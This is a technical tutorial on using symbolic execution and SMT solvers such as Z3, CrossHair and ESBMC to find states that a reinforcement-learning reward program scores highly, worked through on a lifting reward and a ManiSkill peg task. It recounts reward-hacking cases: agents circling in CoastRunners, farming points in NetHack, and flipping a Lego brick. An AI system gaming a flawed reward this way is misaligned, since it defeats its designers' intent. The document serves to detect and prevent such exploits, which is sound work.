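# Finding the states that maximize a reward program with symbolic execution and SMT solving

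## What the search does and what it needs

A reward program is code that takes a task's state, and sometimes an action, and returns a number. In reinforcement learning, an agent (such as a robot controller or a game-playing program) repeatedly tries actions and shifts its behaviour towards whatever makes that number larger. Symbolic execution and SMT solving come from software verification, a field that tries to prove things about programs as well as test them. Without needing a trained agent, these techniques can find states that a reward program scores very highly, or prove that no state within given ranges scores above a given number.

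This search is worth doing before training because training is also a search for high reward, and the agent is guided by the reward value without access to the author's intention. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance under the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (rules for choosing actions that may involve chance), this can hold for two reward functions only if one of them is constant. That set includes many policies that no training run would reach, so the theorem doesn't show that every reward program will be hacked in practice. It does rule out a useful reward program that is safe whatever the agent does, so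 the more modest goal is to find where a particular program rewards the wrong thing.

Such places turn up regularly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising results in machine learning, 16 of them new and firsthand. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents camped in the early levels and killed monsters for points that were meant to guide them towards finishing the game. In the boat race CoastRunners, an agent circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course. Dharna and colleagues consider shaping rewards particularly vulnerable. Designers add these small rewards for intermediate progress when agents would reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it.

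The mistake can be very small. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Rewarding only the finished stack didn't work, because random movement almost never produces one, so they added rewards for reaching the first brick and for grasping it. The grasp reward required the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table, which they described as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". During the design work, the agent learned to earn this reward by flipping the brick over, because the code measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. DeepMind (2020) later described the reward as one for the height of the brick's bottom face. A comment on the essay's LessWrong posting, *Specification gaming*, describes it more exactly as a fixed reward given once the bottom face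 was above 3 cm. So the fault lay in an `if` with a threshold, and in the belief that the arm must be holding any brick that passed it.

### The lifting reward

A smaller program of the same type is enough to show every step by hand. It scores a robot that should lift an object off a table:

```python
def lifting_reward(d, h, c):
    r = -d
    if c:
        r = r + 1
    if h > 0.1:
        r = r + 20 * h
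    if h > 0.3:
        r = r + 5
    return r
```

Here d is the gripper's distance from the object, between 0 and 2 metres; h is the object's height above the table, between 0 and 1 metre; and c is a contact flag, true when the gripper touches the object. The score starts at −d, so it rises as the gripper moves closer. Contact adds 1 point. If the object is above 0.1 m, the score gains 20 points per metre of height, and if it is above 0.3 m, the score gains another 5 points.

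The author wants the gripper to hold the object at 0.3 m. A few states and their scores:

| State | d | h | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper touches the object on the table | 0 | 0 | true | 1 |
| Gripper holds the object at 0.3 m (what the author wants) | 0 | 0.3 | true | 7 |
| The same, one millimetre higher | 0 | 0.301 | true | 12.02 |
| Object in the air at 1 m, no contact | 0 | 1 | false | 25 |
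| The same, gripper as far away as it can be | 2 | 1 | false | 23 |

The author presumably treated height as a sign of holding, much as Popov and colleagues did, but the code never connects h with c. The problem is worse than it appears from the table, because every state with h above 0.3 scores more than 9, whatever the gripper is doing, and no state at or below 0.3 scores more than 7. An agent that gets the object past 0.3 m by any means, such as throwing it or triggering a simulator bug, does better than one that does the task as intended.

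A reader who is told to look can see this in nine lines of code, but a reward program with forty branches and a dozen inputs has to be searched automatically.

### One path by hand

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of values. The inputs d, h and c remain symbols, called symbolic inputs, and the run carries them through its arithmetic. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the symbolic state that the engine keeps at each point in the run. This state consists of the next statement, a store that gives each program variable an expression over the symbols, and the path condition. The path condition is the conjunction of branch conditions that an input must satisfy to reach that statement along the current path.

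On one path, the gripper does not touch the object and both height tests succeed. The ranges of d and h hold throughout.

| Step | Value of r | Path condition |
|---|---|---|
| `r = -d` | −d | true |
| `if c` fails | −d | not c |
| `if h > 0.1` succeeds | −d + 20h | not c, and h > 0.1 |
| `if h > 0.3` succeeds | −d + 20h + 5 | not c, and h > 0.1, and h > 0.3 |

An assignment changes the middle column, and a branch changes the right-hand one. The run ends with a single expression, −d + 20h + 5, which gives the score of every state that satisfies the path condition. There are infinitely many such states, and the run covers all of them. Substituting d = 0 and h = 1 gives 25, which is what the code returns for those inputs. Running the program on numbers gives the same result as running it on symbols and substituting the numbers afterwards, a property that King (1976) called commutativity in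 *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*.

The table follows one choice at each `if`. A full symbolic execution must also consider the other choices, and King's rule for this is still the basic one. At a branch with test q, the engine checks whether the path condition implies q or "not q". If it implies one of them, the run continues in that direction with the path condition unchanged. If it implies neither, some inputs go each way, so the run forks into two, one with q added to its path condition and one with "not q". On the path above, the run forks at the test `h > 0.3`, because a height above 0.1 may or may not exceed 0.3. On a path where `h > 0.1` has failed, the run does not fork at that line, because a height of at most 0.1 cannot exceed 0.3.

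Each finished path therefore has at least one input that takes it, and no input takes two paths. So the paths divide the space of states into separate pieces, and a single formula gives the score within each piece. In the lifting reward, all these formulas are linear in d and h, which makes them easy to maximize. In larger programs, the number of pieces becomes a problem because every fork can double it (path explosion).

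### What the solver answers

Applying King's rule requires deciding whether one condition implies another. Today an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does this. *Z3* (2008), which presented a solver from Microsoft Research, describes the SMT problem as deciding logical formulas with respect to background theories such as arithmetic, bit-vectors and arrays. A theory fixes what kind of values the unknowns take and what symbols like + and < mean for them. The choice of theory can change the answer. For example, "h > 0.1 and h < 0.2" has solutions over the real numbers but none over the integers.

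An SMT solver usually has two layers. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, by Bjørner and Nachmanson, describes theory solvers that cooperate around a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Suppose the engine has to check whether `h > 0.1` can be false while `h > 0.3` is true. The SAT solver treats these as two unrelated statements, p and q, so it accepts the combination "not p and q". The arithmetic solver then finds that h ≤ 0.1 and h > 0.3 exclude each other and returns the pair as a conflict. The SAT solver rules out that combination and looks for another. No other combination fits the query, so the search ends without a solution.

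A solver can give one of three answers. Suppose we ask whether any state on the hand-run path scores above 7, that is, whether the ranges, the path condition and −d + 20h + 5 > 7 can all hold together. The solver answers *sat*, which means a solution exists, and returns a witness, a concrete state that satisfies all the constraints, such as d = 0, h = 0.5 and c false. Anyone can check the witness by running the original code on it, which here gives 15. A plain SMT solver stops at the first solution it finds, so the witness scores above 7 but may not be the highest-scoring state on the path.

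If the 7 is raised to 25, the solver returns *unsat*, meaning no solution exists, because the expression cannot exceed 25 when h is at most 1 and d is at least 0. This proves the bound for every state on this path, but not for other paths. The path that differs only in having the contact flag set scores one point more, so a bound for the whole program has to cover all the paths.

The third answer is *unknown*, which means that the solver ran out of time or memory, or that its methods do not settle formulas of that type. An unknown is not evidence for or against the bound. It should never come up for the lifting reward over the real numbers. But *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) lists nonlinear arithmetic and floating-point numbers among the constraints that are still hard for solvers, and reward programs contain plenty of both.

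The solver may choose any values within the ranges, including physically impossible combinations. In the table's 25-point state, for example, the gripper is at distance zero from an object that it does not touch, and nothing holds the object up. A real robot may never reach that state. After a sat result, someone still has to check whether a trained agent could reach the state that the solver found. If the ranges include every state that the environment allows, an unsat result means that the agent will never receive a score above the bound in a single step.

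A search over single states also misses some exploits. In CoastRunners, each target was worth its points, but the targets respawned in a spot where a boat could keep circling. Dharna and colleagues conclude that one has to analyse the whole environment, not just the reward function. A solver can account for respawning targets only if the formula encodes the respawning.

### Why not try states at random

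Random sampling is the obvious alternative, and it works very well for the lifting reward. If we draw d, h and c uniformly from their ranges, seven draws in ten will score above the author's intended state, so finding such states doesn't require a solver.

Random sampling can take too long when very few inputs reach a branch. Suppose the robot's software also passes a 32-bit mode number m to the reward program, and a forgotten debugging line adds 100 points if m equals 10. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) uses a test of this form. A random value takes the branch with a chance of one in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. At a million evaluations per second, finding it takes about 72 minutes on average, which is still bearable. If the line tests two such numbers, the average rises to more than half a million years. Both versions are trivial for a solver, because the path condition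 includes the required values, such as m = 10, and the solver can read the witness directly from it.

Godefroid and colleagues put the chance at 0.5 for their own tool, which starts from a random input and then uses the branch conditions to choose the next input. In their example, a function crashes when x differs from y and 2x equals x + 10. The first run, with x = 269167349, doesn't crash, but the tool records that 2x ≠ x + 10 held. It then solves the negated condition, 2x = x + 10, to get x = 10, and the second run crashes.

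A branch too narrow for a sampler is often too narrow for an agent as well, since both explore by trial and error. But an agent takes many steps, its inputs are far from uniform, and it only has to reach the 100 points once for training to start reinforcing whatever led to them. Sampling also can't prove that no state scores above a given bound, as an unsat result can, because even after a million draws without such a score, the next draw might have one.

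Sampling's one large advantage is that it works on anything that runs. A solver needs a formula, and there may be no usable formula for a call to a physics engine or a large neural network. Godefroid and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when a program multiplied two unknowns, which the linear arithmetic they assumed could not express. In that case their tool substitutes the concrete value from the current run and continues, but from then on it no longer reports that it has covered all paths.

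### Where the techniques come from

Several researchers proposed symbolic execution in the mid-1970s. One of them was King at IBM, where he and his colleagues had been building an interactive system called EFFIGY since 1973. It handled only integers, and when it could not settle a branch it asked the user to type "go true" or "go false". King wrote that the theorem proving an `if` requires was "mechanically impossible" even for modest programming languages. Symbolic execution needed better solvers and ways to rely on them less. In 2005 DART ran programs on concrete and symbolic values side by side, which is now called concolic testing, and crashed 65 percent of the roughly 600 externally visible functions in an open-source telephony library. *KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) applied symbolic execution to 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs. Three of those had been in the GNU core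 utilities, some of the most heavily tested open-source code, for over 15 years. Z3 appeared in the same year, and Bailey and Nicholas credit SMT solvers of its generation with making King's idea practical. In the 2010s solvers added support for optimization modulo theories (OMT), which finds the solution that makes a given term as large as possible, where a plain SMT solver returns any solution. Most of this work was about crashes and security holes. A reward program rarely crashes, but the same machinery can be used to find how large its return value can get.

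### The order of work

The search needs the source code of the reward program, a range for every input, and a question that can be written as a formula. A small program called a harness declares the symbolic inputs, sets their ranges and calls the reward program. The question is usually a bound query, which tests whether any allowed state scores above a given number. Adding an intent predicate, a formula that is true when the task is done as its author meant, makes the question more specific. For the lifting reward, one might search for a state that scores above 7 while c is false.

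The next step is to choose between exploring the paths one at a time, starting with those that seem likely to score high, and translating all of them, up to a fixed number of loop iterations, into a single formula (bounded model checking). An optimizing solver can then search the resulting formulas for the maximum directly, so nobody has to guess bounds. The difficulty depends on the arithmetic. Products, roots and exponentials of real numbers need different methods from the linear terms of the lifting reward, and a proof that has to hold for the program as the machine runs it must model floating-point rounding exactly. On realistic code the solver will at some point time out, and one then has to simplify the question or split it up. Finally, one runs each witness through the original code and, if there is one, the simulator, and records which inputs, ranges and arithmetic each unsat result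 covers.

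## Turning reward code into a question for a solver

A solver takes variables, ranges and a formula, but reward code for a robot is rarely written that way. It reads positions from a physics simulator, scores thousands of simulated robots at once, and calls functions that can't be written as a formula. Before the first query, someone has to list what the code reads, reduce it to a function of plain numbers, give each number a range, replace the calls that a solver can't handle, and choose a tool.

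### What the reward reads

The list of inputs has to come from the body of the code, because the function's arguments usually name few of them. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* contains the stock reward terms of a widely used robot-learning framework. Nearly all of them take one large object called `env`, plus some settings, and get everything else from `env`. One term compares the current action with the previous one. Another can average the readings of a ray sensor to correct for uneven ground, and a third reads the velocity the robot was told to reach. All of these values are inputs, but thresholds and weights can stay constants if the configuration fixes them for the whole training run.

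The inputs can be quantities computed from the raw simulator values. For example, the *Basic Manipulation* tutorial for SAPIEN, a robot simulator, defines a lifting task close to our running example. Its reward is (1 − tanh(10 × d)) + h / (2 cm), where d is the distance from the robot's hand to a cube and h is the cube's height above its resting place. The code computes d and h from the positions of the hand and the cube, which are six numbers in total. Declaring d and h as the inputs instead leaves two numbers and removes the square root needed to compute d.

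This shortcut ignores any connection between the two quantities. The solver can still choose every possible combination, along with some impossible ones, so a proved bound still holds.

### From a batch to one state

Modern simulators run many copies of an environment in parallel. Their reward functions take tensors (multi-dimensional arrays) whose first axis indexes the copies, and return one score per copy. The solver needs only one copy's score.

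ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.lift_peg_upright* is a typical case. A robot arm has to stand a 24 cm peg on its end, and the reward works on PyTorch tensors throughout. Its main operations translate as follows:

| Batched code | For one state |
|---|---|
| `p[:, 2]` | `z`, the height of the peg's centre |
| a norm with `axis=1` | `dist`, the distance from gripper to peg |
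| a rotated axis times the vertical, then `abs()` | `tilt`, from 0 (flat) to 1 (upright) |
| the grasping mask sets entries to 1 | `if grasping: reach = 1` |
| `reward[info["success"]] = 3` | `if success: r = 3` |

The last two rows are easy to miss. The original contains no `if` in its reward function, but assigning to selected entries of a tensor is a branch, and a solver has to treat it as one. The scalar version is short:

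```python
def peg_reward(tilt, z, dist, grasping, success):
    r = tilt + 1 - tanh(5 * abs(z - 0.12))
    reach = 1 - tanh(5 * dist)
    if grasping:
        reach = 1
    r = r + reach / 5
    if success:
        r = 3
    return r
```

This reduction is valid only if no operation mixes the copies. The sums, means and maxima in Isaac Lab's reward terms all run within one copy, but a custom reward that subtracts the batch average would make one robot's score depend on the others. A simple test is to score a batch of two states, change the first, and check whether the second score changes. After that, one can compare the scalar version with the original on a few thousand random states, with extra states on both sides of every threshold.

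### Ranges and stubs

The limits on an input, such as 0 to 1 m for h, should come from the arm's reach, the joint limits and the conditions under which the simulator ends an episode. They have to match the range the simulator allows, which is often much wider than the range the robot uses when it does its job.

Suppose the author reasons that the task is over at 0.3 m and limits h to [0, 0.3]. The line that adds 5 points can then never run, the highest possible score is 7, and "r above 10" comes back unsat. That result is correct for the stated range, but the 25-point state still exists when training starts. A range that is too wide does less damage, since it produces impossible witnesses that someone can inspect and reject. It still needs an upper limit, because otherwise the lifting reward has no maximum. A stated range also excludes the special floating-point value NaN ("not a number"),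 since 0 ≤ h is false when h is NaN. This matters in practice because the Python tool CrossHair has deliberately tried NaN and the infinities as inputs since version 0.0.58, according to its *Changelog*.

We replace each call that the solver cannot analyze with a stub, a function that returns a fresh unknown restricted only by what we can state about the real function. ManiSkill's reward calls the simulator to check whether the gripper is grasping the peg, and the stub for that call can return either true or false. One of Isaac Lab's reward terms counts the body parts whose recent contact force exceeded a threshold, so its stub can return any whole number from zero to the number of parts.

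Random numbers can be handled the same way. According to ESBMC's *Supported Features*, the verifier treats Python's `random.uniform(a, b)` as an arbitrary number between a and b. If the reward adds noise, the solver may choose the noise too, so the maximum is the score under the most favorable draw, whereas training responds to the average. A learned model, such as a network that estimates from a camera image whether the task is done, can be replaced by a stub that returns any value between 0 and 1. A bound proved with this stub holds for every network with that output range, but a witness may depend on an output that the real network would never give in that state.

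Every assumption added to a stub can hide an exploit. For example, a stub might assume that h above 0 implies contact, because objects don't float. This is false for a thrown object, which is in the air with nothing touching it. The assumption forces h to be 0 when there is no contact, so the best score without contact drops from 25 to 0. Every unsat answer depends on the stub's assumptions, so they belong in writing next to it.

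### Who writes the harness

For the lifting reward, the harness has five lines after the import. This one uses only functions that ESBMC documents, and it assumes that the reward's arguments carry type annotations:

```python
import random

d: float = random.uniform(0.0, 2.0)
h: float = random.uniform(0.0, 1.0)
c: bool = random.random() < 0.5
r: float = lifting_reward(d, h, c)
assert r <= 10.0
```

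Running this file in ordinary Python tests one random state, while running it through ESBMC checks whether any values in those ranges break the assertion. ESBMC's `__ESBMC_cover` command reports whether any input can reach a given line with a given condition true. Adding one of these commands for each branch of the reward is a good way to check the harness itself. It would have exposed the mistaken range [0, 0.3], because ESBMC would have reported the branch `h > 0.3` as unreachable.

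Writing a harness for a program with dozens of inputs is tedious, so one would like a language model to do it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, tested how well this works on 200 warnings that two automatic bug detectors had raised about Android kernel drivers. Of these, 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. In their system, EVIDENT, a language model writes a C harness that builds the objects a driver expects and calls the driver. A conventional program analyser, Frama-C's Eva plug-in, then decides whether the reported error can occur. Unlike an SMT solver, which solves for a witness, Eva computes a superset of the values each variable can take, so when it rules an error out, the error is impossible in that harness.

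The analyser can't detect whether the harness leaves something out, so EVIDENT checks three things before it accepts a result. The inputs must still have their full range when the driver starts, the analysis must reach the suspicious operation, and it must not skip an intermediate step that the detector reported. In one case, the model gave an index its full range and then inserted a test that returned early for large values. EVIDENT catches this by comparing the values right after they are set with the values just before the call.

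With four different language models, EVIDENT discarded between 78 and 102 of the false alarms and none of the real bugs. Systems in which the language model made the decision itself discarded between 4 and 18 of the 40 real bugs. They were better at clearing false alarms with the three stronger models. With GPT-5.5, for example, they discarded 123 to 127, against 102 for EVIDENT, and their overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher. To find out which restriction mattered, Li and colleagues removed them in turn, again with GPT-5.5:

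| Variant | False alarms discarded | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Inputs have their full range, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full range and checks, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| Complete system | 102 | 0 |

In eight of the nine cases in the top row, the model chose too narrow a range, the same mistake as capping h at 0.3. When the model was given the analyser's results and made the final decision, three of its four errors were mistakes about how C handles integers.

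The zero in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it appears. Li and colleagues developed their checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, though a different model wrote those harnesses, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from one detector. Even zero misses on 40 new, independent bugs would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 7 percent. The difference between nine and one is more informative because it isolates the effect of a single choice. It suggests that a language model may write the harness but shouldn't pick the ranges.

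EVIDENT gives every number the full range of its C type, which suits inputs that an attacker controls but not reward code. A double-precision number goes up to about 10³⁰⁸, and a maximum computed over that range would be useless. For reward code, the ranges should come from the simulator's configuration or from a person, and the model can write the stubs and the calls around them. EVIDENT's approach uses about 50 cents of model use and ten minutes of computing per case, so it is practical to repeat whenever the reward changes.

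### Choosing a front end

The shortest route for a small reward is to retype it with Z3's Python interface:

```python
from z3 import *
d, h = Reals("d h")
c = Bool("c")
r = -d + If(c, 1, 0) + If(h > 0.1, 20*h, 0) + If(h > 0.3, 5, 0)
s = Solver()
s.add(0 <= d, d <= 2, 0 <= h, h <= 1, r > 10)
print(s.check())    # sat
```

Retyping the reward code as a Z3 formula means replacing each `if` with an `If` expression, because Python cannot branch on a symbolic value. `max` and `and` need replacing for the same reason. This method gives full control over the arithmetic and direct access to Z3's optimizer, but if the formula contains a typo, a proof about it may not hold for the original code. The side-by-side test on random states can catch such typos here too.

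CrossHair avoids the retyping by calling the ordinary Python function with objects that imitate numbers but hold Z3 expressions, as *How Does It Work?* explains. When Python reaches an `if`, CrossHair uses Z3 to check whether the condition could be either true or false. If so, it picks one outcome at random, adds it to the path condition, and tries other choices on later runs. An experimental command, `crosshair search`, can look for the inputs that score best on an objective, which is close to what we want. But CrossHair's *related work* page describes the tool as good at finding counterexamples and generally unable to prove that a property holds, so it can return sat but seldom a trustworthy unsat.

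CrossHair also treats floating-point numbers as real numbers on most runs and only occasionally uses exact floating-point arithmetic, which is much slower. It keeps a power symbolic only when the exponent is a small whole number, so it checks a square root written as `x ** 0.5` only at particular values. NumPy and PyTorch do their arithmetic in compiled C code, which is hard for CrossHair to analyze, so a tensor reward should be rewritten in scalar form first. According to CrossHair's *Limitations*, the tool actually runs the code with arbitrary arguments, and its protection against side effects doesn't cover C modules. This makes it unsafe to use on a function that can move a physical arm.

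ESBMC, a bounded model checker that began with C, can prove bounds. It supports nine languages, according to *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey co-written by the tool's lead developer. For Python, ESBMC translates the annotated syntax tree into its own intermediate program, executes that symbolically and passes the resulting formula to an SMT solver. It handles branches, floats and much of the standard `math` module, including `exp`, `tanh` and the distance functions `hypot` and `dist`.

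However, its NumPy support is unsafe for this purpose. According to ESBMC's *Limitations*, arrays are plain lists without shapes, broadcasting or indexing of the form `a[i, j]`, and functions such as `np.sqrt` and `np.sin` return a constant placeholder. ESBMC would accept a reward that measures distance with `np.sqrt` without reporting an error, but the proof would treat the robot's distance from the object as constant. Several built-in functions are also only partly supported. For example, `min` and `max` take only two arguments or one list.

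Porting the reward to C allows the use of older and more heavily tested tools, mainly KLEE and CBMC. Dantas and colleagues trace ESBMC and CBMC to the same code base. CBMC relies mainly on a SAT solver, while ESBMC can use any of several SMT solvers, which matters for some kinds of arithmetic. KLEE has only limited support for floating-point inputs, so using it would mean rewriting the reward in whole numbers. This is easy for the lifting reward. With d and h in millimetres and the score in thousandths of a point, the reward becomes −d, plus 1000 for contact, plus 20h if h is above 100, plus 5000 if h is above 300. An unsat answer then covers only heights and distances in whole millimetres.

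For most projects, the scalar Python version is the best one to build first. You can test it against the original, CrossHair and ESBMC both accept it as input once it has type annotations, and rewriting it for Z3 or C is much easier than rewriting tensor code.

### Four questions

Once the reward is in this form, most questions we would want to ask about it fall into four kinds. In the table, r is the lifting reward, r′ is a second version of it, and the usual ranges apply.

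| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can any state score above 10? | r > 10 | sat, for example d = 0, h = 0.5, c true (16 points) |
| What is the highest score? | maximize r | 26, at d = 0, h = 1, c true |
| What is the highest score when the task is not done? | maximize r while c is false | 25, at d = 0, h = 1 |
| Do two versions ever differ by more than 0.5? | \|r − r′\| > 0.5 | depends on r′ |

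In the top row's example, the gripper touches the object half a metre above the table, and in the 26-point state it touches the object at one metre. Both look like successful lifts, so a reviewer would probably conclude that the reward works. The 25-point state, in which nothing touches the object, does not appear in either result. A bound query can return any state above the bound, including a good one. A plain maximum returns one of the best states, which in the lifting reward includes contact because contact is worth 1 point.

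Maximizing the reward with c constrained to be false excludes all the good states, so any state the solver returns is a failure with a high score. Here the failure scores 25 points, compared with 7 for the intended state.

Comparing two versions is most useful after a repair. Let r′ be the lifting reward with both height tests changed to also require contact, as in `if c and h > 0.1`. The query is sat. At d = 0, h = 1 and c false, the old version gives 25 and the new one gives 0, which is the change we wanted. Adding "c is true" makes the query unsat, even with the tolerance lowered to zero, so the repair changes no score in any state with contact.

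The same question can check a port to another language or a refactoring. CrossHair has a command for it, `diffbehavior`, and the tool's *The Details* page shows it comparing edited code with the last committed version. The command reports any difference, so checking for a gap above 0.5 requires writing a function that returns whether the gap exceeds 0.5 and comparing it with one that always returns false. Like CrossHair's other commands, `diffbehavior` can miss cases, so finding no difference doesn't show that the versions agree.

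### Writing the intent predicate

The search for high-scoring failures needs an accurate definition of failure, which the success test that comes with most environments may not provide. In SAPIEN's lifting task, the episode counts as done when the cube has risen more than 2 cm, and the agent gets 100 extra points. Like the reward, this test depends on the cube's height and not on the gripper, so a cube that the arm has knocked into the air passes the test and earns the agent the 100 points. With this test as the intent predicate, that state counts as a success. The reward then looks excellent, because the highest score for a failure is 2 and every success scores more than 101.

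ManiSkill's peg task looks safer because it has a separate success test with its own geometry. In the scalar version above, a failure scores at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, while every success scores exactly 3. The success test requires the centre of the peg to be 12 cm above the table, to within 5 mm, and one of the three angles describing the peg's rotation to be close to 90 degrees. According to the description at the top of ManiSkill's file, this is the angle about the y axis, but the code reads the third angle, the one about z.

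Because of this difference, a peg can pass the angle test while lying flat. A peg lying along the x axis is in the position that the code treats as zero rotation. Turning it 90 degrees about the vertical keeps it flat but changes its angles to 0, 0 and 90 degrees, which pass the test. If the gripper holds it 12 cm above the table, it counts as a success and scores 3, whereas the other terms alone would have given it at most 1.2. The query that finds this state requires `success` to be true and `tilt` to be below 0.5, and its formula includes the code of the success test instead of a free stub. A query for high-scoring failures could never find this state, because the environment counts it as a success.

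Whoever writes an intent predicate should therefore start from the task description, before looking at the reward, and use quantities that the reward and its success test don't use. For the peg, that means its angle from the vertical. For the Lego brick of Popov and colleagues, whose reward measured a height, it would have been contact on both fingers. It is also worth asking the solver for one state that satisfies the predicate, since a predicate that no state can meet would label everything a failure.

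A good predicate usually has several clauses, and each needs its own query. The lifting reward is meant to get the object held at 0.3 m, so suppose the predicate requires contact and a height between 0.29 and 0.31 m. The best state that meets it scores 12.2. If we ask for the highest score with the whole predicate false, the solver can violate whichever clause gives the highest score, and it returns 26 for a gripper that has carried the object up to one metre. That query doesn't return the state without contact, which scores 25. Running one query per violated clause finds both states. It also shows that the repair with `if c and h > 0.1` fixed only one of the two problems, because the best score without contact falls to 0 but lifting the object far too high still scores 26.

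If a clause concerns something the reward never reads, such as the object's speed, the solver can set it to any value without changing the score, so breaking that clause always returns the overall maximum. This is a real finding for the lifting reward, because the code gives the same score to an object flying past at one metre as to one that the gripper holds still.

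## Exploring the paths and steering towards high reward

The most direct way to find the highest score is to explore the reward program one path at a time, compute the highest score on each path, and keep the best. The lifting reward has only six paths, so this takes a fraction of a second. Larger programs can have more paths than any computer could explore, so most of the effort goes into choosing which paths to explore and showing that the others can't give a higher score.

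### The executor's loop

A symbolic executor keeps a list of symbolic states that it hasn't finished running. In outline, it does this:

```python
waiting = [start]
while waiting:
    s = choose(waiting)              # takes one state off the list
    s.run_to_branch_or_return()
    if s.returned:
        record(s.condition, s.r)
    else:
        for side in (s.test, Not(s.test)):
            if feasible(s.condition, side):
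                waiting.append(s.copy_with(side))
```

The inner loop applies King's rule with one solver query for each side of the test, and `copy_with` adds that side's condition to the copy's path condition. If the solver returns unknown, that side has to count as feasible, because dropping it could lose the best path. The rule inside `choose` determines the search order.

In the lifting reward, the list grows from one state to two at `if c` and to four at `if h > 0.1`. Three tests with two outcomes each give 8 syntactic paths, meaning paths that exist in the text of the program. But two of the four states that reach `if h > 0.3` already contain h ≤ 0.1, so they can go only one way. This leaves 6 feasible paths:

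| c | h > 0.1 | h > 0.3 | Score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | −d | 0 |
| false | false | true | infeasible | |
| false | true | false | −d + 20h | 6 |
| false | true | true | −d + 20h + 5 | 25 |
| true | false | false | −d + 1 | 1 |
| true | false | true | infeasible | |
| true | true | false | −d + 1 + 20h | 7 |
| true | true | true | −d + 1 + 20h + 5 | 26 |

Computing the right-hand column generally requires an optimizing solver. Here, every score decreases as d increases and never decreases as h increases, so we can set d to 0 and h to the largest value the path allows.

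The exploration takes 14 feasibility queries, two for each state that reaches a test. It shows more than the maximum alone, because the 25-point path without contact has its own row next to the 26-point path.

### How fast the paths multiply

A reward program with 20 independent tests has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. If the solver needs 10 milliseconds for each, exploring them all takes about 2.9 hours, which is still practical. With 30 tests it takes about four months, and with 40 tests about 350 years.

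Reward code often has more branches than it seems to, because an executor that steps through `abs`, `max` or a clipping function may fork inside it. Clipping a number to a range, for example, has three outcomes. The scalar version of ManiSkill's peg reward has two `if` statements, and the absolute value in its height term can add another fork.

The number of paths grows even faster with time steps. An agent tries to increase its total reward over an episode, so we may want to find the highest total that ten calls of the lifting reward can give. If the ten states are independent, the six paths through each call combine into 6¹⁰ paths, about 60 million, and exploring them at 10 milliseconds each takes a week.

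In reality the steps depend on each other. Suppose the object starts on the table and can rise or fall by at most 0.2 m per step. Then it can't move from 0.1 m or below to above 0.3 m in one step, or back. This removes about 90% of the paths, but 5.9 million remain, and each further step still multiplies that number by almost five.

Symbolic execution may never finish a loop whose length depends on an input. If a reward loops over the contact points and their number is symbolic, the executor forks after every iteration into one copy that leaves the loop and one that continues. *Verifying a Sparse Matrix Algorithm Using Symbolic Execution* (2025) puts small bounds on such inputs, based on the small scope hypothesis that almost all bugs already appear on small inputs. That assumption is reasonable for crashes, but a maximum can depend directly on the bound. If each contact point adds 1 to the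 reward, a search limited to three contact points will report a maximum of 3, however many the simulator allows. For rewards, the loop bound should therefore come from the simulator, like any other range.

### Search order

An executor that can't explore every path should visit the best ones early. KLEE offers several search orders. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before it returns to the last fork, which keeps the list of waiting states short. Breadth-first search advances all states together, and several other strategies choose the next state at random, with different weights.

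*Empc* (Yao and She, 2025) adds a new search order to KLEE. Before the run, it computes a minimum path cover, the smallest set of paths that together pass through every block of code. In the paper's introductory example, three paths cover a program that has six. During the run, the executor prioritizes states that follow one of these paths. If the solver finds that a chosen path is infeasible, the tool uses the dependencies between branches and blocks to pick another state.

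Yao and She compared this order with KLEE's own strategies on 12 real programs, with ten runs of ten hours each. Empc covered 19,853 basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch), 19.6 percent more than the 16,602 covered by breadth-first search, the best of KLEE's strategies. Empc came first on 10 of the 12 programs. On one program it used 93.5 percent less memory than the alternative that used the least, excluding depth-first search, but on two others it used about three times as much.

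Coverage is the wrong goal for a reward search, however. In the lifting reward, the path on which all three tests succeed covers every line. No other path can then increase coverage, so nothing directs a coverage search to the 25-point path, which is a new combination of branches through code already covered.

A search can instead rank states by an estimate of how promising each one is. *Abstracting Path Conditions* (2011) describes one such search order, Fitnex, which measures how close a path has come to a target line. For a reward, the natural estimate is the highest score a state could still reach.

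### Merging, summaries and seeds

State merging joins two states that have reached the same line. After `if c`, for example, the executor has one state with r = −d + 1 and another with r = −d. It can replace them with a single state that has r = −d + If(c, 1, 0) and the path condition "c or not c", which is always true. The merged state describes exactly the same inputs and scores as the original two. In the ten independent steps, merging after each contact test reduces 60 million paths to 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

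Merging makes each query harder because the solver now has to consider the cases inside the `If` expressions, so the 10 milliseconds per path may no longer hold. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) shows that a loop of up to m rounds can produce a number of states proportional to m, and that if later branches use the merged value, the formula grows at least with the square of m. The paper's remedy is to group states whose path conditions follow a regular pattern and describe each group with one quantified formula (a statement about all indices in a range). Merging at every branch would give a single formula for the whole program, which is close to what bounded model checking produces.

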